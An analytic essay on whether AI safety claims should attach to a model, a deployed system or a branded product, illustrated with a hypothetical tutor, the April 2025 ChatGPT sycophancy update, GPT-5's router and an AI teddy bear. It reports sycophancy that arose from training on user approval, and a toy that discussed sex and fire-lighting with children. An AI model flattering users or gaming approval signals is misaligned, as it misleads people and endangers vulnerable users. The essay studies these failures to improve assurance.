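# Should Safety Assurances Attach to the Model, the System or the Branded Product?

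## What a safety assurance covers: model, system or product

A safety assurance is a claim, backed by evidence, that something is acceptably safe. It may be a test report, a certificate, an official approval or a written argument. An assurance for a kettle or a child's car seat covers what the buyer takes home, which is a copy of the item the laboratory examined. But a product that runs on artificial intelligence can come to differ from the version that was assessed. Much of its behaviour depends on a model, a trained network that turns inputs into outputs, and a company can replace the model overnight without changing the product's name, logo or manner of speaking.

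Ada is a hypothetical tutoring assistant for children aged eleven to fourteen. It has a friendly voice and often answers a question with a smaller question. The firm that sells Ada rents the underlying model from a large developer. When Ada launches in September, three documents support the claim that it is safe. The developer has published a system card, which reports the safety tests it ran before releasing the model. The firm keeps a file of its own tests, in which staff posed as pupils and tried to get Ada to write their essays, or told it about bullying at school. Ada's website also displays a seal from an outside assessor: "Ada: safe for classrooms". In January the firm switches Ada to a cheaper model, and the pupils don't notice the change.

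The system card is still accurate about the old model, which other companies may go on using, but Ada no longer uses that model. The firm's file describes the old model working with Ada's instructions and filters, a combination that no longer exists. Some of its pages may still apply, such as those on a filter that blocks phone numbers. The seal carries the name Ada, which is still correct, so nothing on the website looks out of date, even though the assessor never examined the version of Ada that now answers the children.

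### What can change under a name

The three documents concern three different objects. The *model* is the trained network alone, fixed by its weights, the numeric values that training produced. The *system* is the model plus everything else that shapes its behaviour in use. The *branded product* is whatever the firm offers as Ada, including the persona and packaging, regardless of what runs underneath. The firm or its suppliers can change each layer of the system separately.

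| Layer | What it is | A change to it in Ada |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers inside the model | The firm rents a different model |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that reach the model before each conversation | A new line asks for more praise |
| Retrieval | A store of documents from which the system fetches passages | A new edition of the textbook |
| Tools | Other software that the model can operate | Ada gains web search |
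| Filters | Separate checks on what goes in and what comes out | A looser limit on violence, for history lessons |
| Sampling settings | How much chance enters the choice of each next word | More variety in Ada's answers |
| Serving software | The programs that run the model | A faster engine with different rounding |

Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, add hardware and request routing to this list, and observe that providers often update such layers without changing the public name. Someone other than the tutoring firm may make the change. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that many applications depend on a model that a third party maintains and may update without notice. Unlike an aircraft maker, which can freeze its software after certification, Ada's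 maker can freeze only the layers it controls.

Specialists do not always make clear which object they mean. Google DeepMind published a detailed argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week on the argument for three months. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that they could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also included its tools, long-term memory and guardrails. The boundary can also move. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a case in which the system under assurance is at first a model with its guardrails, then expands to include a supervising layer that someone adds around them. An assurance therefore needs to state which components it covers as well as name the model or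 system.

### Evaluation, certification, approval and safety case

People often use these four words interchangeably, though they describe different acts. *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) defines evaluation as assessing something against specific criteria, with or without running it. Evaluation in this sense includes verification, which confirms that a system meets its specified requirements, and validation, which confirms that it suits its users' intended uses. Ada could pass verification but fail validation if it refused to write essays, as its specification requires, but refused so broadly that no pupil could get help with a draft.

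An evaluation produces findings. In certification, a body with the standing to do so also declares that the item meets a stated standard. The declaration's value depends partly on what the body could see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "frontier AI auditing" for rigorous third-party work with deep and secure access to non-public information, because public products and company statements leave out too much.

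*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) considers three points at which a government might require approval for advanced AI: before training, before releasing the weights, and before opening access through a programming interface. It also describes two US Federal Aviation Administration certificates. A type certificate approves an aircraft's design and component parts, and a production certificate lets a manufacturer build duplicates of that design. This distinction is relevant to Ada because a passenger can learn something about a particular aeroplane from the approval of its design only if somebody has also established that the aeroplane matches the design.

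Lee and colleagues describe a safety case as a documented, structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context of operation. They break it into claims, evidence, and the reasoning that connects the two. One claim for Ada might be that it directs a distressed child to a trusted adult. The evidence would be a set of staged conversations, and the reasoning would explain why staged conversations are a fair guide to real ones. After the January change, a reader could go through the safety case and mark the evidence that came from the old model, but couldn't do this with the seal on the website, which lists no evidence.

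### Bound and unbound claims

Conventional software security has long tied claims to specific versions or files. A public record of a flaw lists the affected versions, and an audit of a device's built-in software cites a hash, a short string computed from the file that changes if the file is altered. These details let a later reader check whether they have the software described in the report, though they don't make it safe. Ristea and Mavroudis set out what it would take to make the same check possible for claims about online AI services.

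They start with an identifier, *i*, which is any handle people use to refer to a system: "Ada", "Ada version 3.2", a hash. A context, *c*, is an occasion of use, with its time, user, region and type of account. A *resolution*, *r*, is the mapping that leads from the identifier to an actual configuration, *s*, so that

r(i; c) = s

where *s* takes in every layer that could materially affect the behaviour under test. An identifier that leads nowhere resolves to ⊥, the symbol for "nothing". The identifier has *referential stability* over a range of contexts *C* if r(i; c) is the same configuration for every *c* in *C*. A claim about *i*, meant for use across *C*, is *bound* if the identifier is stable over *C* and does not resolve to ⊥. Otherwise the claim is *unbound*.

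For the seal, let *i* be "Ada" and let *C* be the school year. The configuration r("Ada"; c) has the old weights in October and the new ones in February. The claim "Ada is safe for classrooms" is therefore unbound over the school year. It would have been bound if the assessor had limited it to the autumn term and no other layer had changed in those months. Dimensions other than time also matter. If the firm first tried the cheaper model in half its schools, "Ada" would resolve to two configurations on the same morning.

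The range *C* must also extend back to the test. Suppose the assessor examines an early copy of Ada in August, the firm changes the model on launch day, and then nobody changes anything for a year. After launch, the name is stable, but it refers to a configuration that no assessor has seen. Ristea and Mavroudis guard against this by splitting every safety claim into two assertions. The first is that some configuration was evaluated and showed the property in question, and the second is that people who use the identifier reach that same configuration.

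Some identifiers are more reliable than others at referring to the same thing over time. In Git, the program most developers use to track versions of code, a branch name is designed to move along with new work, a tag should stay put but its owner can move it, and a commit hash always refers to the same content. "Ada" behaves like a branch. A snapshot, a model version offered under a dated name, is closer to a tag because it relies on the provider's promise not to change it. A survey of OpenAI's version identifiers by the same researchers gives reason to doubt how much such a promise guarantees.

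The weak spot in the definition is the word "materially". If a replacement server counts as a material difference, hardly any claim about an online service will stay bound for long. If only a change in behaviour counts, somebody has to repeat tests to check whether the claim is still bound, and avoiding that work was a large part of the reason for having an identifier.

The definition distinguishes a wrong claim from an unbound one, though the two can look alike from outside. Suppose an assessor reported that Ada would not write a whole essay on request, but in February a parent finds that it will. If the assessor's tests were poor and Ada always did this, the claim was wrong. If the assessor was right about the autumn configuration and the parent is using a different one, the claim is unbound. The parent may also have asked in a way the assessor never tried. A stable identifier would rule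 out a change of system as the explanation. Without one, the parent, the assessor and a regulator can argue indefinitely. Better tests would fix a wrong claim but not an unbound one, which calls for records and identifiers. An unbound claim may still be true, since the new model may well be safer than the old one, but the old evidence gives no reason to think so.

Informal trust can also become outdated when a system changes. A teacher who has used Ada for a term has learned where it makes mistakes in algebra and when to check its answers. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) describes how users can keep relying on what they learned about an earlier version after an update. It proposes disclosing only changes that are sufficiently relevant to the person concerned, because announcing every change would overwhelm users with notices. For formal findings, Brundage and colleagues want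 each audit to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when a key one fails. Under that rule, the January change would have ended the seal if the seal had named the model as an assumption and somebody had told the assessor.

### Attaching the assurance to the model

Attaching the assurance to the model is efficient, because a developer's model may underlie thousands of products and one thorough examination can serve them all. Brundage and colleagues concentrate on the developers of the most capable models partly for this reason, and they add that an audit of a downstream company would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the model or system beneath it. Another argument is competence. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) favour a different answer, but in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* they note that tendencies such as deception may arise during training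 and that a model's users will generally have little ability to detect them. A tutoring firm with twenty employees lacks the means to look for them. The result is also clear when the firm swaps models, because the old assurance stays with the old model and Ada has whatever assurance the new one has.

But the developer did not test a tutor for twelve-year-olds. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) argues that when business customers use a model, the provider knows the model best but does not face the full context of its use. A model can pass every test on its system card and still be unsuitable for unsupervised use by an unhappy child.

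It is also hard to say when one model ends and another begins, because developers make new models by training old ones further, combining them, or surrounding them with other software. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a duty to report every small tweak would be unworkable, while a looser criterion could easily miss the changes that matter. Technical thresholds can also miss capable models. SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. OpenAI's o1-mini, released the same month, outperformed many leading models at mathematics and coding, but Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that it almost certainly fell below that threshold.

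### Attaching it to the system

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make the best-known argument for looking at the whole system in *AI safety is not a model property*. They argue that whether an output does harm usually depends on facts the model never receives. The text of a phishing email, for example, is ordinary office prose, and the malicious part is the page it links to. Another of their examples, cheating on homework, applies directly to Ada. A request for five hundred words on the causes of the First World War reads the same whether it comes from a pupil with an essay due or a teacher preparing a sample answer. The information that can distinguish the two is in Ada's login records and homework lists, which are part of the system.

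Engineers in other fields have long thought this way. Xia and colleagues note that showing a car's model recognises objects well enough for parking does not show that the car can manoeuvre safely or avoid obstacles. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) adopts the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's principle that safety emerges from a whole system and never from one component. It criticises developers' safety frameworks, and the laws that build on them, for covering only the model and its perimeter.

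Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about misuse, and think their argument applies less strongly to accidents, bias or hostile inputs. They exempt material that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children, and still see some use in testing models. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe replied that some safety measures belong at the model level and others at the system or deployment level, and that blanket rules in either direction do not help. That seems right about where to put a safeguard, but an assurance may need to cover more than the part that contains it. Ada's maker may rely entirely on the model's training to refuse dangerous requests and still owe parents a claim about Ada as a whole, because a new system prompt could weaken those refusals.

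Attaching the assurance to the system makes it fragile, because it then depends on every layer in the table above, and the firm controls only some of them. A looser idea of "the same system" would help, and *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ferrario, 2025) provides one. Ferrario rejects the rule that an artefact stays the same only while it keeps the same parts, since nothing could then persist through change. On his account, an AI system persists if it keeps its technical function, its list of commitments (accuracy, fairness, transparency and so on) and a compatible level of success in meeting them. In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, Ferrario (2026) applies this account to a hospital triage system. When its provider adds fairness constraints and a new way of explaining decisions, the list of commitments changes, and the old system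 ceases to exist unless the provider had written such changes into the commitments beforehand. He finds a similar logic in the EU AI Act, where a "substantial modification" triggers a fresh assessment.

By this standard Ada could still be Ada after the January swap, which the definition of a bound claim does not allow. The firm would have to show by measurement that the new Ada meets its commitments as well as the old one did. Ferrario's criterion helps the firm decide what to measure again, but it does not justify using old results in place of new ones.

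### Attaching it to the product or the company

Parents choose Ada without having heard of the model, and if something goes wrong they will complain to the firm named on the invoice. An assurance for the branded product covers the thing people recognise, and a court can fine a company. But as with the seal, a brand can remain in use after everything an assessor examined is gone.

One response is to assure the organisation that makes the changes. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that regulation of the most advanced AI should apply to companies, for instance those spending more than $1 billion a year on relevant research and development, whatever the properties of their individual models. They argue that a drug that has left the factory does not usually become more dangerous because of something its maker does later, whereas a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe financial product risky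 overnight. Ada resembles the financial product in this respect. Under their scheme, a covered developer would report regularly on new capabilities and dangerous tendencies across all its systems. Between those reports, it would also disclose any major decision likely to add serious risk, whether it described the decision as releasing a new model or adjusting an old one. Brundage and colleagues likewise want auditors to examine a company's practices as a whole, because they think it is a mistake to judge overall risk from one component.

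Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections. The first is that companies might divide their spending among subsidiaries to stay under the threshold. They reply that courts and bank regulators already know how to look through such arrangements, and that few firms could plausibly try. They are more troubled by the second objection, that dangerous capabilities may spread to developers well behind the leaders, whom the rule would miss. They admit they have no very good answer for how to regulate those developers. A more recent proposal in Lawfare would place all frontier developers under a self-regulatory body with legally binding rules. Its critics fear both that the industry would capture the body and that the regulation would be stifling.

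Neither scheme would cover Ada's maker, which trains no frontier models and spends far less than a billion dollars. Ball and Ramakrishnan designed theirs to determine which companies the law should cover, not what a certificate should name. A company-level assurance could be extended to small firms, and it would remain valid after the January swap because it concerns how the firm decides and tests. A parent would learn from it that the firm has a sound procedure for changing models. To learn whether the firm followed that procedure in January, and what it found, the parent would need a separate record tied to the new configuration.

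## ChatGPT in April 2025: the same name with changed behaviour

In April 2025 about 500 million people a week used ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. By default it ran on the model GPT-4o, which OpenAI altered several times without renaming. An update that reached all users on 25 April made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. The updated model also fuelled users' anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

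OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two accounts. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much reliance on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates and describes the release checks. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and ended the next day. Staff watched usage and complaints over the weekend and had concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm without retraining. On Monday they began to restore the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

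The product was called "ChatGPT" and the model "GPT-4o" throughout. In a three-sentence release note on 25 April, OpenAI mentioned better handling of memories, stronger problem-solving in science, and "subtle changes" in how the model responds. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that researchers who had evaluated GPT-4o a few days earlier could not know whether their findings still held.

### How the changes combined

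OpenAI starts with a network already trained on a large body of text and trains it further on examples of good answers. It then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour.

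The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. Some invented numbers show how this can go wrong. Suppose a candid answer to a bad business plan scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight *w* and the main signal has weight 1 − *w*, the totals are

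candid: 0.8 − 0.4*w*  flattering: 0.6 + 0.3*w*

The flattering answer wins once *w* exceeds about 0.29, although nobody has changed how the main signal scores anything.

The update included new memory features and fresher training data, among other changes. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

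### The release checks

OpenAI tested the combined model with *offline evaluations*, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts. These covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good.

In *expert trials*, which staff call "vibe checks", experienced model designers talk to the new version at length. Some of them reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives a somewhat different account, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the candidate, known internally as HH, too eager to prolong conversations and validate users. Three employees said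 the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion happened outside the formal tests, but the interviews suggest that some staff had identified the fault quite precisely.

*Safety evaluations* could block a launch. They mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and answers to high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also measured hallucination (confident false statements) and deception, but mainly to track progress. It did adversarial testing and checked for severe risks under its Preparedness Framework only for potentially frontier models and risky new product features. A personality update to an existing model would not normally qualify for either.

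The last check was an *A/B test*, in which OpenAI gave a small share of users the new version and compared their reactions with those of other users. OpenAI measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Users liked HH, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that they were more likely to come back to it daily. But the test relied partly on approval ratings, as the training had. If those ratings had pushed the model towards flattery, the flattery was likely to count as an improvement in the test.

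None of the checks measured sycophancy directly, although Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for it in 2022. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI also had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The scores were good but the testers were uneasy. OpenAI chose to launch, and later called this the wrong decision.

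The rollback also restored a version with a known fault, so a version's earlier use does not guarantee that it is safe. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI returned to a late-March version called GG, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, had named as one of the updates that made ChatGPT too sycophantic. Going back further would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding.

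### What OpenAI promised and what followed

In the second account, OpenAI undertook to

- treat problems with behaviour, including personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even on qualitative evidence;
- add sycophancy tests to the release process, and improve its offline and A/B tests;
- give hands-on testing more weight in launch decisions;
- let volunteers try some versions before launch, in an "alpha" phase;
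- test more widely whether models follow the Model Spec;
- announce even subtle updates, and explain their known limitations.

The first account also promised a choice of default personalities, which ChatGPT now offers.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports offline sycophancy scores of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for the faster of the two main GPT-5 models, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so some of the offline gain may come from the model learning to do well on the scoring. This is unlikely to explain all of the gain, because the A/B tests on real traffic also showed a drop.

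The record on announcements is weaker. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list limitations for a voice update in June 2025, including occasional drops in audio quality. The notes on small updates to the "Instant" models in February, March and May 2026 describe improvements in tone and style but list no known behavioural limitations. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026) quotes Altman calling the February update "Not a huge change", although OpenAI had said it learned from April 2025 that no launch is small. A note of 4 February 2026 records that OpenAI had unintentionally reduced one model's "Extended" thinking time on 10 January. Anyone who tested that setting between those dates was not testing its usual configuration.

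Outsiders cannot easily check whether staff doubts now stop launches, because a cancelled update may leave no public trace. The release notes up to August 2026 do not mention an alpha phase. They do record one quick reversal in June 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a version of a smaller model, o4-mini, after less than a week because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content. The notes have no entry for that version's release.

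### One name, several models

GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025, made the names harder to interpret. In ChatGPT it was a set of models behind a router, software that chose which model answered. A fast model handled most questions, a slower "thinking" model handled harder ones, and smaller versions took over when a user reached a usage limit. OpenAI continuously trained the router on signals such as when people switched models, so the model chosen for a question could change even if every model stayed the same. Goldman (2025) reported on users' objections in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*.

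The system card describes the router but gives its scores model by model. The differences matter. On jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) about non-violent crime, automated graders judged 6.6% of the fast model's answers unsafe, against 0.5% for the thinking model. If the router sends a share *q* of such prompts to the thinking model, the rate for the routed product would be

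0.5*q* + 6.6(1 − *q*) per cent

The card does not give *q*. Even if it did, the formula would work only if the router's choice were unrelated to how likely each prompt is to succeed. This is doubtful, because the router responds to a prompt's wording.

Some of the testing went beyond single models. Two outside groups spent two weeks attacking ChatGPT's links to other services and identified ten notable problems, and OpenAI ran some adversarial tests in the finished product. OpenAI also reused earlier evidence. It did not repeat its safety evaluations for "thinking-pro", a setting that gives the thinking model more computation, because it considered the thinking model's results strong proxies. It also did not retest the filters for biological risks, which it had carried over from another product.

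In September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that the router would send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model whichever model the user had selected. Later that month, Willison (2025) quoted Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that switching happened message by message and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. On 3 October, OpenAI updated the fast model, GPT-5 Instant, and began sending such conversations to it instead.

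OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) followed on 27 October. It compares the 15 August and 3 October versions of GPT-5 Instant, so it covers one model rather than the routed product. The share of acceptable answers rose from 27.3% to 92.6% on a new test of conversations with signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, and from 50.7% to 97.6% on emotional reliance. OpenAI had built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the low starting scores do not measure how often ChatGPT failed in ordinary use. The addendum does not report a sycophancy score.

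Later cards have used prompts closer to real use without testing the whole product. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI took recent conversations with an earlier model, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and labelled the results automatically. It warned that the results reflect a particular moment because traffic changes. Other models can also affect an answer without writing it. OpenAI has described one that writes short "safety summaries" of earlier conversations, which ChatGPT may use if a serious safety concern comes up later.

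Which model a ChatGPT user gets has come to depend on what the user pays. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reports that in December 2025 OpenAI stopped automatically switching free users and those on its cheap Go plan to reasoning models. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* show that by October 2026 "GPT-6" in ChatGPT meant a model called Sol for most paying users and one called Luna for free and Go users, while the "Pro" reasoning option used a third, Astra.

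### The removal and return of GPT-4o

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and other older models from consumer accounts. Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI gave no notice period and that old GPT-4o conversations would open in GPT-5. After complaints, Altman restored GPT-4o for paying users within days and promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Fifteen days' notice was short for anyone who needed to test a replacement. In May 2026 OpenAI gave 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 days' notice for o3.

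The retirement also affected products that OpenAI's customers had made. ChatGPT users can create their own assistants, known as GPTs, with custom names and instructions. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, GPTs built on retired models would move automatically to the closest newer one, though business, enterprise and education customers could keep GPT-4o in theirs until 3 April. A school that had built and tested a homework helper on GPT-4o would then have had a model swap much like Ada's, without choosing it. Other software could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, where version identifiers raise separate problems.

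### What an assurance for ChatGPT would have to name

An assurance attached to GPT-4o's weights would have stopped covering ChatGPT on 24 April 2025 and applied again once the rollback was complete. But it could have helped against sycophancy only if the assessor had tested for it, and GG shows that the older weights were sycophantic too.

OpenAI returned to the old weights but adjusted the system prompt of the version that stayed in service, so a claim bound to the exact March configuration would not automatically have become valid again. The case for assessing the system is stronger with GPT-5, because its router determines whether a distressed user gets the model that did well in the relevant test. An assessor would need to send realistic conversations through the complete service, on each type of account, and record which model answered. The assessor would also need to date the results,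 because the router keeps learning.

Assurance for the product is also useful. Users' complaints were about ChatGPT, and monitoring the product in use exposed the April fault within a weekend, after earlier checks had missed it. But as in the case of Ada's maker, a promise to monitor updates and reverse bad ones would not have shown that the version answering on 26 April was safe.

### Updates as repairs

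Requiring full re-testing for every change would also delay repairs. The prompt change of 27 April created a configuration that had not been through the usual release process, but waiting weeks for tests would have left hundreds of millions of people with the worse version. The same applies to the October update, on a larger scale. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These cases do not establish how many crises ChatGPT caused, but they make it hard to regard delaying a repair as cautious.

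This argument is strongest for reversals and for narrow corrections to a fault already causing harm. It is weaker for ordinary improvements, which is how OpenAI had presented the April update. Repairs can also have side effects. On a test of short factual questions, the October version of GPT-5 Instant gave wrong answers 52% of the time, compared with 49% for the August version. A sensible rule would let an urgent fix go out after a short set of tests, including one for the fault it is meant to repair, and require the remaining tests soon afterwards. This rule would not have delayed OpenAI much in April 2025, because running a fixed set of prompts for sycophancy is quick compared with training a model, and the testers had raised their doubts before the launch.

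## An AI teddy bear whose model was changed

GPT-4o also ran in other companies' products. One was Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore toymaker FoloToy, with a microphone and speaker inside. The bear sends a child's speech over the internet to a language model and speaks the reply aloud. In November 2025, testers reported that Kumma would discuss sex at length. FoloToy withdrew the bear, changed its software and soon resumed selling it under the same name.

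### What the testers did

The findings came from the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group that has reported on toy hazards for 40 years. For *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), the group's researchers bought four AI toys. One could not hold an internet connection, which left Kumma, a stuffed rocket called Grok made by Curio, and a small wheeled robot called Miko 3.

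The researchers asked each toy where to find things such as knives, pills and matches, and brought up sex, drugs and violence in several ways. They started with brief exchanges, then held conversations of ten minutes to an hour, because a chatbot's safeguards often weaken as a conversation goes on. In one test, they talked to Kumma about a children's cartoon and then about dating before introducing a sexual term.

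In short exchanges all three toys tended to dodge questions on mature topics, though Kumma usually offered some information first. It also said where knives, pills, matches and plastic bags were likely to be found. In long conversations it explained sexual practices in explicit detail and brought up others that the researchers had not mentioned. The other two toys did better. In its normal mode Miko 3 seemed to retain nothing from one question to the next, so its conversations were less likely to drift. That protection came from the system's design, so a test of the underlying model alone would not have detected it.

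Murray and colleagues present samples of what the toys said, and note that the same question could get different answers. They also concede that a child is unlikely to ask about sex in the way their researchers did. Their tests therefore show what Kumma could say, but not how often a child would hear it. Common Sense Media (2026), a group that rates media for families, found that 27% of outputs from the AI toys it tested were unsuitable for children, but that figure also depends on what the testers chose to ask.

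Kumma ran GPT-4o by default, but its owner could choose another model on a website. The sexual conversations took place on GPT-4o, but the bear gave its step-by-step instructions for lighting a match when the researchers had selected Mistral Large, a French company's model. OECD's *AI Teddy Bear Toy Pulled After Giving Harmful Instructions to Children* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, wrongly attributes the match-lighting instructions to GPT-4o. Even before FoloToy changed anything, the name "Kumma" covered different configurations in different homes, so a claim about "Kumma" was not tied to any one of them. For the toys from Curio and Miko, the researchers could not establish which models were running.

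### Withdrawal and return

OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI suspended FoloToy within days for breaking its policies. FoloToy told PIRG that it had stopped selling all its products and was auditing their safety. In Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*, FoloToy's chief executive, Larry Wang, describes the audit as internal.

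When the news agency AFP checked FoloToy's website soon after the withdrawal, the bear was still available at the same price. According to the site, it now used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. FoloToy then announced that it was restarting sales. The technology site Futurism found two versions of GPT-5.1, OpenAI's newest model at the time, among the options on the bear's web portal, and inferred that OpenAI had lifted the suspension. The list shows which models an owner could select, but not which one a new bear would use by default.

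PIRG tested Kumma again in December 2025. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* reports that the bear no longer explained how to light matches or described sexual kinks. Kumma also did well when PIRG tested seven chatbot toys for its 2026 report. It cut off inappropriate conversations, even in longer chats, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026).

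An AI bunny from the firm Alilo did not improve in the same way. It too had given sexually explicit answers in 2025, and Alilo had promised a rigorous review, but the bunny's safeguards failed again a year later. Both companies had announced reviews, so a parent could have learned which review had worked only from someone who tested the toys afterwards.

It is harder to say why Kumma improved. FoloToy had changed the available models and strengthened the safeguards around them, and a test of the finished bear cannot separate the two effects. Pendley (2026), in *Leave the AI teddy bear in the cart this Black Friday*, adds that by the 2026 tests it had become less clear which model the bear used. Kumma's best result is therefore the hardest to attribute to a particular configuration.

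A model's developer may know just as little about the toy. PIRG reported in March 2026 that its researchers had built teddy-bear chatbots in 15 minutes. Da Costa writes in *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* that the major AI companies asked toy developers for little more than an email address and a credit card. A developer that does not know its model is in a toy cannot warn the toymaker that a new version needs testing with children in mind.

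### What a toy's safety marks cover

Toy safety law developed around hazards that a laboratory can find in a sample, so a talking bear can meet all of the following rules whatever it says. In the US, according to Murray and colleagues, a toy may contain no more than 100 parts per million of lead and its paint no more than 90, and each of eight phthalates (chemicals that soften plastic) is limited to 0.1%. Other rules cover small parts, sharp edges, flammability and batteries. In the EU, the CE mark on a toy is the manufacturer's declaration that it meets the legal requirements, which have long covered mechanical, chemical and electrical hazards, among others.

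American law requires a manufacturer that makes a "material change" to a children's product to have the affected product tested again and to issue a new certificate. A change is material only if it could affect compliance with an existing safety rule. A new language model generally does not qualify, because the federal toy standard sets no limits on conversation, though new stuffing may, because it is subject to limits on chemicals.

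Pendley, a trial lawyer who works on children's online safety, wants to close this gap. She compares a new model to a new fabric and argues that whenever a toy's maker switches AI providers, adds conversational abilities or alters the filters, the toy needs a new safety evaluation before the change reaches children. The manufacturer would pay, and outsiders would evaluate significant changes. The existing American rule could accommodate much of this if regulators first wrote a standard for what toys may say. Without that standard, a laboratory could retest the toy after each model change but would have no basis for certifying it.

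### New rules for toys that talk

The EU has gone some way towards such a standard. Its new toy safety regulation (2025/2509) applies from August 2030. Manufacturers of digitally connected toys will have to consider risks to children's mental health, where relevant, in their safety assessments. Every toy will also need a digital product passport, a record that buyers and inspectors can open by scanning a code.

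The regulation does not treat a change of language model as creating a new toy. It keeps manufacturers' general duty to take account of changes in a toy's design or characteristics. A cautious company would read that duty as a reason to reassess a bear after a model swap, but that would be its own judgement. The passport does not settle the matter either, because it covers a type of toy. Two bears of the same type could share a passport while running different models, unless the manufacturer chose to record the model there.

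In the United States, the main proposals would keep such toys away from children altogether. *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (toynews-online.biz, 2026) reports that California will pause sales of AI chatbot toys for under-16s from 1 January. A federal bill that two senators announced in October 2025 would ban chatbot companions for minors. Both measures apply whatever model is inside, so regulators would not need to decide whether changing the model makes a new toy, but the measures would also exclude toys that had passed every test.

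Retailers have also begun to set their own conditions. In November 2026, more than 155 child-safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling chatbot toys for under-16s until independent tests showed they were safe. Amazon removed some of them. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reports that brands must now get approval in advance and meet extra safety and privacy requirements. Fairplay, one of the groups that made the request, says it is unclear how Amazon will do this. If Amazon approves a brand once and does not ask to be told about later changes, the approval will have the same weakness as the seal on Ada's website.

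### Alexa and Alexa+

The models behind products for adults change too. In February 2025 Amazon announced Alexa+, a new version of its voice assistant built on large language models, including its own Nova models and Anthropic's Claude. Customers could still say "Alexa" to their speakers. They could tell from the plus sign that something had changed, but Kumma's owners could not tell this from the toy's name.

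Amazon had published service cards for its Nova models, and Anthropic publishes system cards for Claude. These documents describe the models, so someone assessing Alexa+ would also need to test how it chooses between them, as with ChatGPT's router, what devices it can operate, and how it responds to children.

### A familiar persona over a changed model

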